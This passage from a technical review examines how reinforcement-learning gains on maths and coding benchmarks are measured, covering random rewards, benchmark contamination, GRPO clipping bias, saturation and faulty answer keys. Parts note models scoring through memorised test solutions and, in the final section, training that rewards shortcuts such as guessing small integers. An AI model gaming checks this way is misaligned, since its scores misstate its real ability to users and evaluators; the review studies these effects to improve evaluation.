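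If researchers test a new algorithm only on Qwen models and mathematics, a large gain over the base model is therefore weak evidence that the algorithm learns well from its reward. In this experiment, nearly three-quarters of the gain appeared even when the rewards were random. Comparing the algorithm with GRPO is better, since both start from the same model, but it doesn't remove the problem. If random rewards work by strengthening habits the model already has, a variant that strengthens them faster could beat GRPO by two points without learning anything more from correct answers. Shao and colleagues found that two published methods, TTRL and training on a single example, worked well on Qwen models but often failed on others.

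### A habit and a bad prompt

Before training with random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers to MATH-500, although it could not run the code and had to make up the output. Those answers were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. The training eventually raised the share of answers containing Python to 95.6%. Forcing the model before this training to begin its answers with a sentence about using Python raised its accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4%, while the same sentence lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

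Writing Python can't fully explain the gains, because Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved just as much on MATH-500 when Shao and colleagues rewarded wrong answers only if they contained no Python. Writing Python hurts the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, and most of that model's gain from training came from dropping the habit.

The prompt may matter more. Mingqi Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, scored the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 50.6% with its official chat template and 72.2% without it. In a follow-up post to their paper, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the team behind the coin-toss experiment reports that an irrelevant prompt added 19.4 points. The results look quite different side by side:

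| Treatment of Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| Official prompt, no training | 49.4% |
| Opening sentence about Python, no training | 64.4% |
| Irrelevant prompt, no training | 68.8% |
| No chat template, no training | 72.2% |
| Official prompt, random rewards | 70.8% |
| Official prompt, correct rewards | 78.5% |

Random rewards brought the model to about the 72.2% it could already reach without the template, and correct rewards took it roughly 6 points further. The 72.2% comes from a different team's evaluation, but the two teams' scores with the template differ by only about a point, so the comparison is reasonable. Chandak and colleagues complained of this kind of underreported base score, which explains why there was so much room for improvement. It doesn't explain how random rewards could produce the improvement, or show whether the 72.2% reflects mathematical ability or memory.

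### Memorized test problems

Mingqi Wu and colleagues suspected memory, since Qwen's developers train on huge amounts of text from the web, where the older benchmarks appear with their solutions. They tested for this by showing the model only part of each problem:

1. Cut the problem off after 40%, 60% or 80% of its text.
2. Give the model the beginning without a chat template, and let it continue with the most likely token each time.
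3. Check whether the continuation matches the missing text exactly.
4. Check whether the continuation also contains the correct answer to the full problem.

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the opening "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It completed the question word for word, including the number 2²⁴, and then solved it. Llama-3.1-8B, given the same opening, generated a different question.

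The table shows how often each model reproduced the missing text exactly after seeing 60% of a problem.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B-Base | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 32.0% | 3.8% |
| AMC (83 problems) | 42.2% | 33.7% | 41.0% | 0% |
| AIME'24 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 23.3% | 0% |
| AIME'25 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
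| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The top three rows are hard to explain without contamination. A good mathematician can't guess the exact wording of the other half of a problem, and the Qwen models can't either when the problems are new. Newer Qwen models have the same weakness, including Qwen3-8B-Base, which Huang and colleagues used to test MGE-PO.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B correctly answered 53.6% of MATH-500 problems after seeing 60% of the text of each, while Llama answered 2.4%. On AIME'24, averaged over 16 samples, Qwen scored 18.3% with the whole problem and 14.2% with the first 40%. On AIME'25, its scores were 6.9% and zero. Much of Qwen's AIME'24 score therefore seems to come from recall.

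The test can be wrong in both directions. A model may guess the missing words if there are only a few. Given 80% of the text, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 16.7% of the AIME'25 problems, which it can't have memorized. A model may also know a problem but fail to recite it. Qwen3-8B, which is Qwen3-8B-Base with further training, completed only 5.8% of MATH-500 when given 60% of the text. The further training probably changed how the model responds to an unfinished sentence rather than erasing what it had read. A low completion rate therefore doesn't rule out contamination, although a high rate on an old benchmark is strong evidence of it.

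### Random rewards on new arithmetic

Mingqi Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination explains the effect of random rewards by using problems that no model could have memorized. They wrote a program that combines whole numbers up to 100, and their fractions, squares and cubes, into expressions of 1 to 20 steps, and called the resulting dataset RandomCalculation. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, keeping 300 of each for validation.

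The answers are long decimals, so a right-or-wrong checker would almost never give a reward. They used a graded one instead. For a model's answer $a$ and a true answer $b$,

$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right)$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. An answer of 210 when the truth is 200 loses the full 0.5 for absolute error and 0.025 for relative error, which leaves 0.475.

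With this reward, the model improved steadily until its typical answer was better than the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards gave small, unstable gains on five-step problems and almost none on ten-step problems. Rewarding errors made performance collapse. The team concluded that contamination, rather than strong mathematical ability, was the main cause of the gains on MATH-500.

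The first half of that conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't support the second half. RandomCalculation is new, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B does badly on it, and multiplying out ten steps to several decimal places has little in common with a competition problem about divisors. If random rewards only bring out skills that a model already has, they should fail here too. Separating the two explanations requires new problems that are well within the model's ability.

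There is also some evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B does more than recall answers on the old benchmarks. Shao and colleagues note that it stays accurate when the numbers in a familiar problem change, which changes the answer too. The model may have memorized a method for that kind of problem as well as particular answers.

### Competence without leaked answers

In *Mirage or Method?*, Haoze Wu and colleagues looked for cases where a model can do the task and the test is uncontaminated. Their main example is the Operation part of KOR-Bench, a benchmark that uses invented rules. Neither Qwen2.5-7B nor Llama-3.1-8B could complete any truncated Operation problem, even when given 80% of the text. But both often solved the problems when allowed many attempts, which gave them a high pass@k, the team's measure of "model-task alignment". The team trained both models on logic puzzles from another dataset,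 SynLogic, and, for the mathematics tests, on mathematics.

| Model and test | Before | Random rewards | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, Operation | 27.2% | 53.6% | 82.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 45.2% | 32.7% | 62.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | 1.5% | 10.2% | 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 40.8% | 57.5% | 71.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Operation | 60.4% | 69.2% | 76.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH-500 | 32.5% | 26.8% | 38.6% |

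Random rewards raised Qwen's Operation score by 26.4 points with no sign of leakage, and they also helped Llama on that task. On BBH, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, they lowered Qwen's score by 12.5 points. Correct rewards helped in every case. Random rewards can therefore raise scores without contamination, but they can also lower them substantially where the model is less capable.

The classification isn't as neat as this suggests. Before training, Qwen's single answers were better on BBH than on Operation, but repeated attempts helped it much more on Operation. "Alignment" here therefore partly means that the model could solve many problems in repeated attempts that it usually failed in one. SynLogic is an exception, since random rewards added 8.7 points even though the team counts it as poorly aligned.

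The prompt problem also affects the mathematics row. Mingqi Wu and colleagues scored the untrained Qwen2.5-7B at 67.6% on MATH-500 without a chat template and 40.0% with one. The 40.8% in the table is close to the lower score. Random rewards raised the model to 57.5%, still below its untrained score without the template, and correct rewards raised it to 71.0%, only 3.4 points above that score. Much of the mathematics gain may therefore come from fixing the format. The same could be true of Operation, though rewarding the format alone added only 10.0 points there.

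Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide stronger evidence that random rewards can raise scores without leakage. They took checkpoints from OLMo-2-7B's original training and trained each for 500 steps with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic word problems. The checkpoint from the end of pretraining scored 2.5% before reinforcement learning. Rewarding correct answers added an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards added 4.3. The next stage of the original training, called mid-training, used more carefully selected and task-focused text. After only 5 billion tokens of it, the starting score was 13.5% and random rewards added an average of 26.8 points.

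The problems were new, so the model can't have memorized their answers. But it may have learned the task from many similar problems during mid-training.

Individual results varied widely around the average. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four gained little or nothing. Across the twelve mid-training checkpoints, the average effect of random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. These results suggest that random rewards sometimes bring out a skill the model already has and sometimes damage it. A single run, or the best of several, gives little idea of which outcome is typical.

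In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens, so there was nothing to solve. The model's starting score on real problems was 20.5%. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a math problem, the best of 32 runs reached 68.5%. Without the instruction, every evaluation score was between 14.5% and 23%. Even for a best run, that gap is too large to be explained by chance in the scoring. To improve, the model needed a cue about which skill to use, but no actual math problems.

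### Drift caused by the algorithm

None of this explains how a coin toss changes the model in a useful direction. In theory it shouldn't. A policy gradient is the direction in which to change the parameters to increase the expected reward. Write $\pi(y)$ for the probability of answer $y$ and $r$ for its reward. If $r$ has nothing to do with $y$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big] = \mathbb{E}[r]\sum_y \pi(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla\sum_y \pi(y) = \mathbb{E}[r]\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

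The probabilities of all answers add up to 1, so making one answer more likely makes others less likely. If every answer has the same chance of a reward, no change to the model can increase the expected reward.

In a 2025 research note, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested four algorithms by using each to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH with random rewards. Accuracy stayed flat with RLOO and REBEL, which follow the true gradient or something close to it. It changed considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping. GRPO improved the model with one training seed and made it worse with another.

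Clipping can cause such a drift because it treats likely and unlikely tokens differently. Suppose several random updates on one batch have raised a token's probability above GRPO's upper limit of 1.2 times its old value. Answers with a positive advantage no longer raise it, but answers with a negative advantage still lower it, so on average the probability falls back. Below the lower limit of 0.8 times the old value, the opposite happens and the probability rises again.

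Mingqi Wu and colleagues work through two cases. A token with a probability of 0.5 has limits of 0.4 and 0.6. Its probability can reach both, and the corrections roughly balance. A token with a probability of 0.85 has an upper limit of 1.02, which is unreachable because a probability can't exceed 1. The downward correction therefore never happens, while the upward one still can, so the token tends to become even more likely. This applies to any token with a probability above 1/1.2, or about 0.83.

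Oertell and colleagues reproduced the drift without a language model, using a two-armed bandit, a standard toy problem in which a program repeatedly chooses between two options and receives a reward. Both options gave the same average reward. The plain policy gradient showed no bias toward either option, while GRPO drifted toward whichever one the program was more likely to choose at the start.

This matters for judging new algorithms, which often change the clipping rule. DAPO's upper limit of 1.28, for instance, lowers the threshold in the calculation above from 0.83 to 0.78. Such a change affects both the drift and how the algorithm learns from correct answers, and a MATH-500 score combines the two effects.

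How much of the gain on MATH-500 comes from clipping is still in dispute. Shao and colleagues removed the effect of clipping in three ways, including making a single update per batch so that the ratio stayed at 1. Over 650 steps, none of the runs they plotted this way matched the gain with clipping. In their revised abstract of February 2026, they give clipping bias as the explanation. But they also found that runs without clipping were very unstable, and that some seeds reached high scores by chance. This is consistent with the theory, because individual updates can be nonzero even when the average update is zero, so a single run can drift far from its starting point.

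Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, argue that the clipping bias is too small to provide a useful signal, and that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's choices are. They think stronger models benefit from random rewards because these models write fewer wrong answers for the rewards to reinforce.

Mao and colleagues tested that idea by training two OLMo checkpoints, one from just before mid-training and one from just after it began, on the same stored answers with the same random rewards. On answers written by the later checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 13.7 points, averaged over 16 runs, and the earlier one gained 2.9. On answers written by the earlier checkpoint, the later one gained 4.5 and the earlier one 0.6. The gain therefore depends on both the quality of the answers and something in the model that learns from them.

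### Where the memorized answers come from

If random rewards do bring out memorized answers in Qwen, it should be possible to find where in the network this happens. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the location by studying Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a version of it trained with spurious rewards. They focused on questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, and treated these questions as leaked.

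They first measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. As training with incorrect rewards went on, Qwen's perplexity fell on the correct answers to MATH-500 problems but rose on the full text of the problems and answers. In Llama and OLMo, both rose. Qwen's results are what one would expect if training had strengthened its recall of memorized answers and somewhat weakened its general command of language.

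To locate the link, they copied internal activity from the trained model into the untrained one, one layer at a time, and checked whether the right answers appeared. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20 of the network's 28, and mainly to the feed-forward blocks, which other research had associated with stored facts. They then restored the original feed-forward weights in those three layers of the trained model. Accuracy on the supposedly leaked questions fell from 98% to 86% on MATH-500 and from 88% to 72% on Minerva. Accuracy on a comparison set from LiveMathBench stayed at 70%.

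Their most careful experiment used a detector that reads layer 19 and weakens 50 neurons there only when a question looks memorized. Training had changed the model's answers to 128 MATH-500 questions from wrong to right. The detector triggered on 79 of these questions, and 19 of the 128 answers became wrong again. It didn't trigger on any AIME'25 or LiveMathBench question. So this part of the network seems to respond differently to old test problems than to new ones, and some of the gain from training depends on it.

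The evidence is weaker on how much of the gain comes from memory. In the detector experiment, 109 of the 128 new answers survived the intervention, though a stronger one might have removed more. The selection of "leaked" questions is also partly circular, because when training turned a wrong answer into a right one, the model could equally have learned to solve the question or to format its answer properly. In the experiment with restored weights, the untrained model already got 78% of the MATH-500 questions right, although it was supposed to have failed them. The team also counts Minerva as contaminated, although Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete only one of its 272 problems in the partial-prompt test.

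Yan and colleagues also found a small gain on LiveMathBench, and the model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random. They attribute the gain to better formatting and to abilities the model already had. So although they designed the study to find memorization, they couldn't use it to explain all of the improvement from spurious rewards.

### Telling the explanations apart

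Most of these explanations are compatible because they concern different parts of the process. Clipping bias or chance can change the model's behavior. The result depends on what the model has already learned, whether that is answers, a habit of writing Python or a skill it seldom uses. A bad prompt lowers the starting score, which makes the gain look bigger. There is good evidence that all of these were present for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

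Only the stronger claims conflict. The Operation and OLMo results contradict the claim that random rewards work only through contamination. Memory may still matter for Qwen's gains on MATH-500, as the difference between AIME'24 and AIME'25 suggests. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open because the studies differ in their prompts, clipping settings and models.

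A better experiment would use new problems in the style of MATH-500, at a level where Qwen often succeeds. If random rewards still raised the score, memorized answers couldn't be the reason. Newly written AIME problems wouldn't work because they are too hard for small models. Scoring the base model with its best prompt would show how much of the gain comes from fixing the format of its answers. Using OLMo would also help, since researchers can search its training data for the test problems instead of inferring leakage from the model's behavior.

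The role of clipping would take the most compute to settle. In the OLMo experiment where scores rose sharply in half the runs, the standard deviation between runs must have been at least 25 points. With that much variation, detecting even a 20-point difference between clipped and unclipped training would take about 25 runs of each.

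## Benchmarks that can no longer tell methods apart

A benchmark is saturated when better methods no longer score higher on it than worse ones. The familiar cause is that models already solve nearly every problem. But a benchmark can also saturate well below 100% if scores rise by about the same amount whichever method researchers use. MATH-500 came close to this for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained most of what it did with correct rewards even when the rewards were random.

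Harder problems remove a ceiling effect, but they don't necessarily help with the other kind of saturation, which depends on the base model and training as well as the test.

### Finished for some models and useful for others

Vals AI no longer runs AIME'24 and AIME'25 on new models for its *AIME* leaderboard because the scores have saturated. It had tested each model on the 60 problems eight times. In April 2026 the leader, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, had 471 right answers out of 480, or 98.1%, and the next two models had 465 each. Sampling alone could easily produce a lead of six answers. Newer problems don't leave much room for improvement either. The best score on LLM Reference's *AIME 2026* page, which collects results from many sources, is 99.2%.

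Yet 62 of the 96 models on the Vals AI list score between 10% and 90%, and the weakest score below 1%. Papers on training methods still use AIME because it is far from saturated for small models such as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, which averages 28.7% on AIME'24. *USA* (2026), for instance, uses AIME'25 and 33 problems from the February 2026 Harvard–MIT Mathematics Tournament to test a method for training language agents.

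A short calculation shows how much the model's starting accuracy matters. Suppose an improvement multiplies the odds of solving a problem (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by 1.2, and write δ for the logarithm of that factor. At accuracy $p$, the improvement adds roughly $\delta p(1-p)$ to the score. With one answer to each of $N$ problems, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/N}$. Dividing the gain by the noise gives

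$$\frac{\text{gain}}{\text{noise}} \approx \delta\sqrt{\frac{N\,p(1-p)}{2}}$$

As a model's score approaches 100%, the noise in the score shrinks, but the gain from a given improvement shrinks faster. The last column below shows how many problems a test needs to detect the same improvement, compared with a test on which the model scores 50%.

| Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain | Problems needed |
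|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 34.0% | 4.0 points | 1.2 times as many |
| 50% | 54.5% | 4.5 | 1 |
| 80% | 82.8% | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| 94% | 94.9% | 0.9 | 4.4 |
| 98% | 98.3% | 0.3 | 13 |

The formula wrongly assumes that all problems are equally hard, but the pattern doesn't depend on this assumption. A model scoring 98% needs about 11 times as many AIME problems as one scoring 30% to show the same improvement, and AIME'24 has only 30 problems.

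Test writers can respond with harder problems, but these may not last long. The research group Epoch AI built the FrontierMath benchmark from unpublished problems by mathematicians. When its hardest part, Tier 4, appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had reached 97.6% and solved the one problem that no AI had solved before, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), and Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* page lists 43 problems, two of them public and the other 41 scored. A score of 97.6% is therefore 40 out of 41, so a better model could solve only one more.

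A test can also be too hard to separate methods. In Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős*, models have to prove or disprove 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, writing each proof in a language that a computer can check. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). The other four AI systems solved none, so the benchmark couldn't rank them against each other. That may change soon, since Epoch AI reported in October that AI systems or people had solved 17 of the 68.

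Other research-level tests do separate the leading systems. In October 2026, First Proof (2026) gave five systems ten research problems and had 30 experts grade the proofs. The best system solved nine, GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven, and a system built on the open-weight model Kimi K3 solved none. But with only ten problems, the difference between nine and seven is too small to trust, while the gap between those two systems and the Kimi K3 system is large enough. A small RLVR model would presumably solve none of the problems.

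A researcher comparing GRPO variants therefore needs a test on which their model scores in the middle of the range, whatever the leading models score. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), which describes the MathArena testing platform, lists tests ranging from Math Kangaroo, a contest mainly for middle-school and early high-school students, to questions drawn from recent research papers.

Pooling several years of the AIME gives more problems of similar difficulty. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) pools 135 problems from 2022 to 2026. But 53 were also in the DAPO training set and two were in the validation data, so the paper reports a second score on the other 80, which include only two problems from 2022 and four from 2023.

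### Errors in the answer key

A model that scores 94% on MATH-500 misses 30 problems, so a one-point gain is five more correct answers. Sampling more answers per problem makes the measured gain more reliable, but it can't correct any errors in the answer key.

*ASyMOB* (2025) cites earlier audits that found mistaken labels or formatting errors in up to 5–10% of the items in mathematics benchmarks. For example, the answer to one OlympiadBench problem is ½√x, but the key lists it as "½, √x", so an automatic checker can't recognize a correct answer. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) also found that later benchmarks had inherited mistakes from GSM8K unchanged.

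A two-point difference between models can still be meaningful when 2% of a benchmark's answer key is wrong. Every model is graded against the same wrong answers, so much of their effect cancels when one score is subtracted from another. *BigO(Bench)* (2025), a benchmark on the running time of programs, measured this by corrupting 15% of its labels. The difference between two models had a standard deviation of 0.57 points when all models shared the same corrupted labels, and 1.52 points when each model had its own set of errors. People implicitly assume the second case when they compare an error rate with a gap between models.

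The errors don't cancel if one model finds the true answer and the other happens to match the wrong key. Here is an invented example with ten wrong keys among the 500 problems:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 490 sound problems | 467 | 466 |
| Really right on the other ten | 8 | 4 |
| Marked right on the other ten | 0 | 3 |
| True score | 95.0% | 94.0% |
| Reported score | 93.4% | 93.8% |

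Method B could match a wrong answer key by making the same mistake as the person who wrote it, or by having memorized it. Either way, the worse method appears better. Ten wrong keys would distort a comparison between models scoring 40% and 50% far less, because hundreds of problems with correct keys would still separate them.

Image classification, where researchers have studied label errors for longer, shows the same contrast. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) compared 34 models on ImageNet. Removing the mislabeled images did not change the ranking on one standard measure. But on just the images whose labels people could correct, the models ranked very differently under the original labels than under the corrected ones. As models approach a perfect score, faulty items account for more of the remaining differences between them, so the overall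 ranking starts to depend on those items.

Choosing problems that strong models fail makes this worse, because it also selects problems with wrong answer keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) examined image benchmarks built this way. On one benchmark, about half of the errors made by the best of 103 models were on images whose accepted labels were all wrong. Accepting additional correct labels raised that model's score from 62.5% to 70.5%. The ranking changed less, with a rank correlation of 0.90, so about one pair of models in twenty swapped places. That is reassuring for a general leaderboard but less so for a paper on a new algorithm, which usually compares models with similar scores.

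Mathematics has similar collections. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) gives scores on AIME'26 and on Apex, a set of 12 competition problems that the leading models of the time couldn't solve. The *Hard or Mislabeled?* result shows that a set chosen because models fail on it needs especially careful checking, but it doesn't show that Apex has wrong answers.

Even expert-written tests need correction. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected or removed 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Of the original 50 in Tier 4, it corrected 12 and removed seven. If correct answers to all 19 had been marked wrong, a perfect model would have scored only 62% on the old version. The scores of 5% in July 2025 and 97.6% in September 2026 therefore come from slightly different tests, though 19 problems can't explain a rise of more than 90 points.

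The practical remedy is to read the remaining failures. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts each apparent failure by cause: the model was wrong, the grader rejected a right answer, or the problem or its reference solution was defective. One person could sort 30 MATH-500 failures this way in a day or two.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

The best-documented case of a benchmark being retired for these reasons is SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks. In each task, a model is given some code and a description of a real bug in it, and its fix counts if the code then passes hidden tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024, after engineers had removed tasks with unfair tests or vague descriptions from an earlier version. In the six months to February 2026, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models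 or the tasks were responsible for the slow progress.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or 82 tasks:

- 49 had tests that were too narrow and insisted on one particular way of writing the repair.
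- 26 had tests that were too wide and checked for things the description never asked for.
- Seven had other problems.

In one task, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`. The task description doesn't mention that name, so a correct fix that gives the function a different name fails.

These counts imply a rough ceiling on legitimate scores. If no model could pass the 82 faulty tasks fairly, the ceiling would be 418 out of 500, or 83.6%, and the leading model was already within three points of it. A model can score higher if it has memorized the original repair. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and that every leading model it tested could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. Near the ceiling, extra points may therefore reflect memorization more than programming skill. OpenAI stopped reporting the score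 and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

The engineers looked only at tasks that a strong model tended to fail, where faults are most likely, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of all 500, well above the earlier estimate of 5–10% on Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, which now labels the benchmark "Flawed". The faulty tests matter less to someone training a model that solves 20% of the tasks, because it would fail most of the faulty ones anyway. Leaked solutions could affect the score of a model at any level.

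### Training on the test itself

None of this explains how a benchmark could saturate in the middle of its range. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, looked for that kind of saturation by deliberately training on the test. They took the 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct and trained each with GRPO in two ways, once on a benchmark's training problems and once on its test problems. They then scored both models on the test problems. They call the model that trained on the test the "oracle", and they define the Oracle Performance Gap as

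$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the oracle's accuracy on the test and $P_{\text{train}}$ is the accuracy of the model that trained on the ordinary training problems. An OPG of 20% would mean that ordinary training falls a fifth short of what the oracle achieves. Chen and colleagues expected a large gap on a test that poses a real challenge, but they found almost none.

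| Benchmark and model | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 3B | 62.2% | 64.6% | 64.6% | 0.0% |
| MATH, 7B | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.1% |
| GSM8K, 3B | 83.0% | 87.0% | 88.0% | 1.1% |
| GSM8K, 7B | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| DeepScaler, 3B | 33.4% | 35.2% | 35.0% | −0.8% |
| DeepScaler, 7B | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.7% |
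| HeadQA, 3B | 55.0% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 0.5% |
| HeadQA, 7B | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.5% |

DeepScaler contains mathematics problems, and HeadQA contains healthcare questions. These figures are from the revised version that Chen and colleagues published in July 2026. The first version gave 74.8% and 74.4% for the 7-billion-parameter model on MATH. Each trained model's score is now an average of ten scorings, with a 95% interval of about one point or less on either side, which doesn't include variation between training runs. The gap also stayed small with DAPO, with a Llama model and on three benchmarks outside mathematics.

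Chen and colleagues conclude that these benchmarks can't reliably measure further progress in reinforcement learning. The measurements look sound, but a small gap has several other explanations.

One explanation for an OPG near zero is that the training worked. Most teachers would be delighted if a student who practiced on other exercises did as well on an exam as one who practiced on the exam itself. Good generalization within one kind of problem would produce the same near-zero OPG as a redundant test, so the metric can't distinguish between them.

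The oracle is also a weak one. The 7-billion-parameter model still got 26% of the MATH test problems wrong after training on them, so it had clearly not memorized the answers. GRPO is an inefficient way to memorize answers because the checker never provides the right one. A much longer run might have raised the oracle's score towards 100% while the other model stayed at 74%, which would have produced a large gap on the same benchmark.

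Contamination could also shrink the gap, because a base model that saw both halves of MATH in pretraining would learn little new from training on the test half. Chen and colleagues argue against this explanation because training raised scores above the base model's. But training can also raise scores on leaked problems, as it did for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500.

They support their reading with a contrast. When they used supervised training instead of reinforcement learning, the gap on MATH was 34.6% for the 7-billion-parameter model, which suggests that the benchmark can expose poor generalization when there is some. The scores behind that figure make it less convincing:

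| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on MATH | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 68.8% |
| Supervised on questions and answers only | 23.6% |
| Supervised on a stronger model's reasoning | 42.0% |
| Supervised on the test problems | 64.2% |

The 34.6% figure compares the last two rows. All three kinds of supervised training made the model worse, even training on the test itself, so the figure compares a method that helped with one that did harm. A fair comparison would need a supervised baseline that at least improves on its starting point. The HeadQA results also seem to contain a copying error, because the two models supervised on the test have the same scores as the untrained models to two decimal places.

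The OPG compares two training sets under one algorithm, so even a gap of zero wouldn't show that a benchmark can't separate algorithms. If GRPO scored 74% with either training set and a better algorithm scored 80% with either, both gaps would be zero, yet the benchmark would separate the algorithms easily. The study found something similar on GSM8K, where the OPG was only 0.2%. The 7-billion-parameter model reached 88.8% with a tenth of the training problems, 91.1% with half and 91.7% with all of them, so the benchmark could still distinguish a poor training set from a good one. On MATH, by contrast, a tenth of the problems produced more than 90% of the gain.

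The experiment does support the narrower claim that training these models with GRPO on similar problems improved them about as much as training on the test problems themselves. Keeping the test problems out of the training set is still necessary, but a good score on them shows only that the model can handle more problems of that kind.

### What an average hides

To study difficulty, Chen and colleagues trained five models, each on one of MATH's five difficulty levels, and scored every model on all five sets of training problems. The models' average scores were nearly the same, but their scores on the hard problems differed much more. On level 5, the 7-billion-parameter model trained on that level scored 64.0%, compared with 52.0% for a model trained on easier problems.

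An average can hide a difference like that. With five equally weighted levels, a 12-point lead on one adds only 2.4 points to the average, and a 3-point loss on each of the other four cancels it.

However, the model scored 64.0% on problems it had practiced, so some of the lead may be specific to those problems. A second experiment used a separate test with the same number of problems from each level.

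| Model and training | Level 1 | Level 5 | Average of all five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 97.5% | 50.0% | 79.0% |
| 7B, trained on level 1 | 97.5% | 50.0% | 79.0% |
| 7B, trained on level 5 | 97.5% | 52.5% | 81.5% |
| 3B, untrained | 92.5% | 22.5% | 69.0% |
| 3B, trained on level 1 | 97.5% | 32.5% | 72.0% |
| 3B, trained on level 5 | 95.0% | 47.5% | 78.5% |

For the larger model, the 12-point lead has shrunk to 2.5 points. Every single-level percentage is a multiple of 2.5, which suggests 40 problems per level, so the lead is probably one problem. The smaller model's 15-point lead would be six problems, or about 1.4 standard errors if the two scores are treated as independent. Chen and colleagues also picked each model's checkpoint by its score on this same test, which inflates the results somewhat. Hard training problems may well help the smaller model, but this test is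 too small to establish that. The smaller model's averages differ by 6.5 points here, so they are not nearly the same.

Reporting results by difficulty is still good advice, because one benchmark can contain both problems that no longer separate methods and problems that still do. Both models score close to the ceiling on Level 1, and such problems mostly dilute the differences on the rest of a test. A paper that reports a one-point gain on MATH-500 would be more informative if it gave the number of problems solved at each level, so readers could see whether the gain came from solving hard problems or from making fewer mistakes on easy ones.

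Splitting a test's results into five equal groups multiplies the standard deviation of each score by about 2.2 and gives a new method five chances to look good in at least one group. Researchers should decide which groups matter before they see the results. If they define the groups by how often the base model succeeds, they also need to score that model again with fresh answers. Otherwise the "hard" group will include problems on which the base model was just unlucky, and the model's score on that group will rise when it is tested again, even without any training.

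## Narrow training and results on new problems and other tasks

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever earns reward during training, including habits that are useless elsewhere. In most RLVR runs, the reward comes from a narrow environment with one subject, one answer format, one checker and one length limit. For example, every problem in the DAPO training set is a mathematics problem with an integer answer. A model trained on it can learn to reason better, but it can also learn to round decimals to whole numbers, guess a small integer when it is stuck, recognize common types of contest problem, or finish before the length limit. The checker rewards all of these equally because it compares only the final answer.

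The same habits raise scores on AIME, which has the same kind of problems and also uses integer answers. A good AIME score therefore can't reveal these habits, even if the training data contain none of the test problems. This may partly explain why Chen and colleagues found that training on a benchmark's training problems worked as well as training on its test problems.

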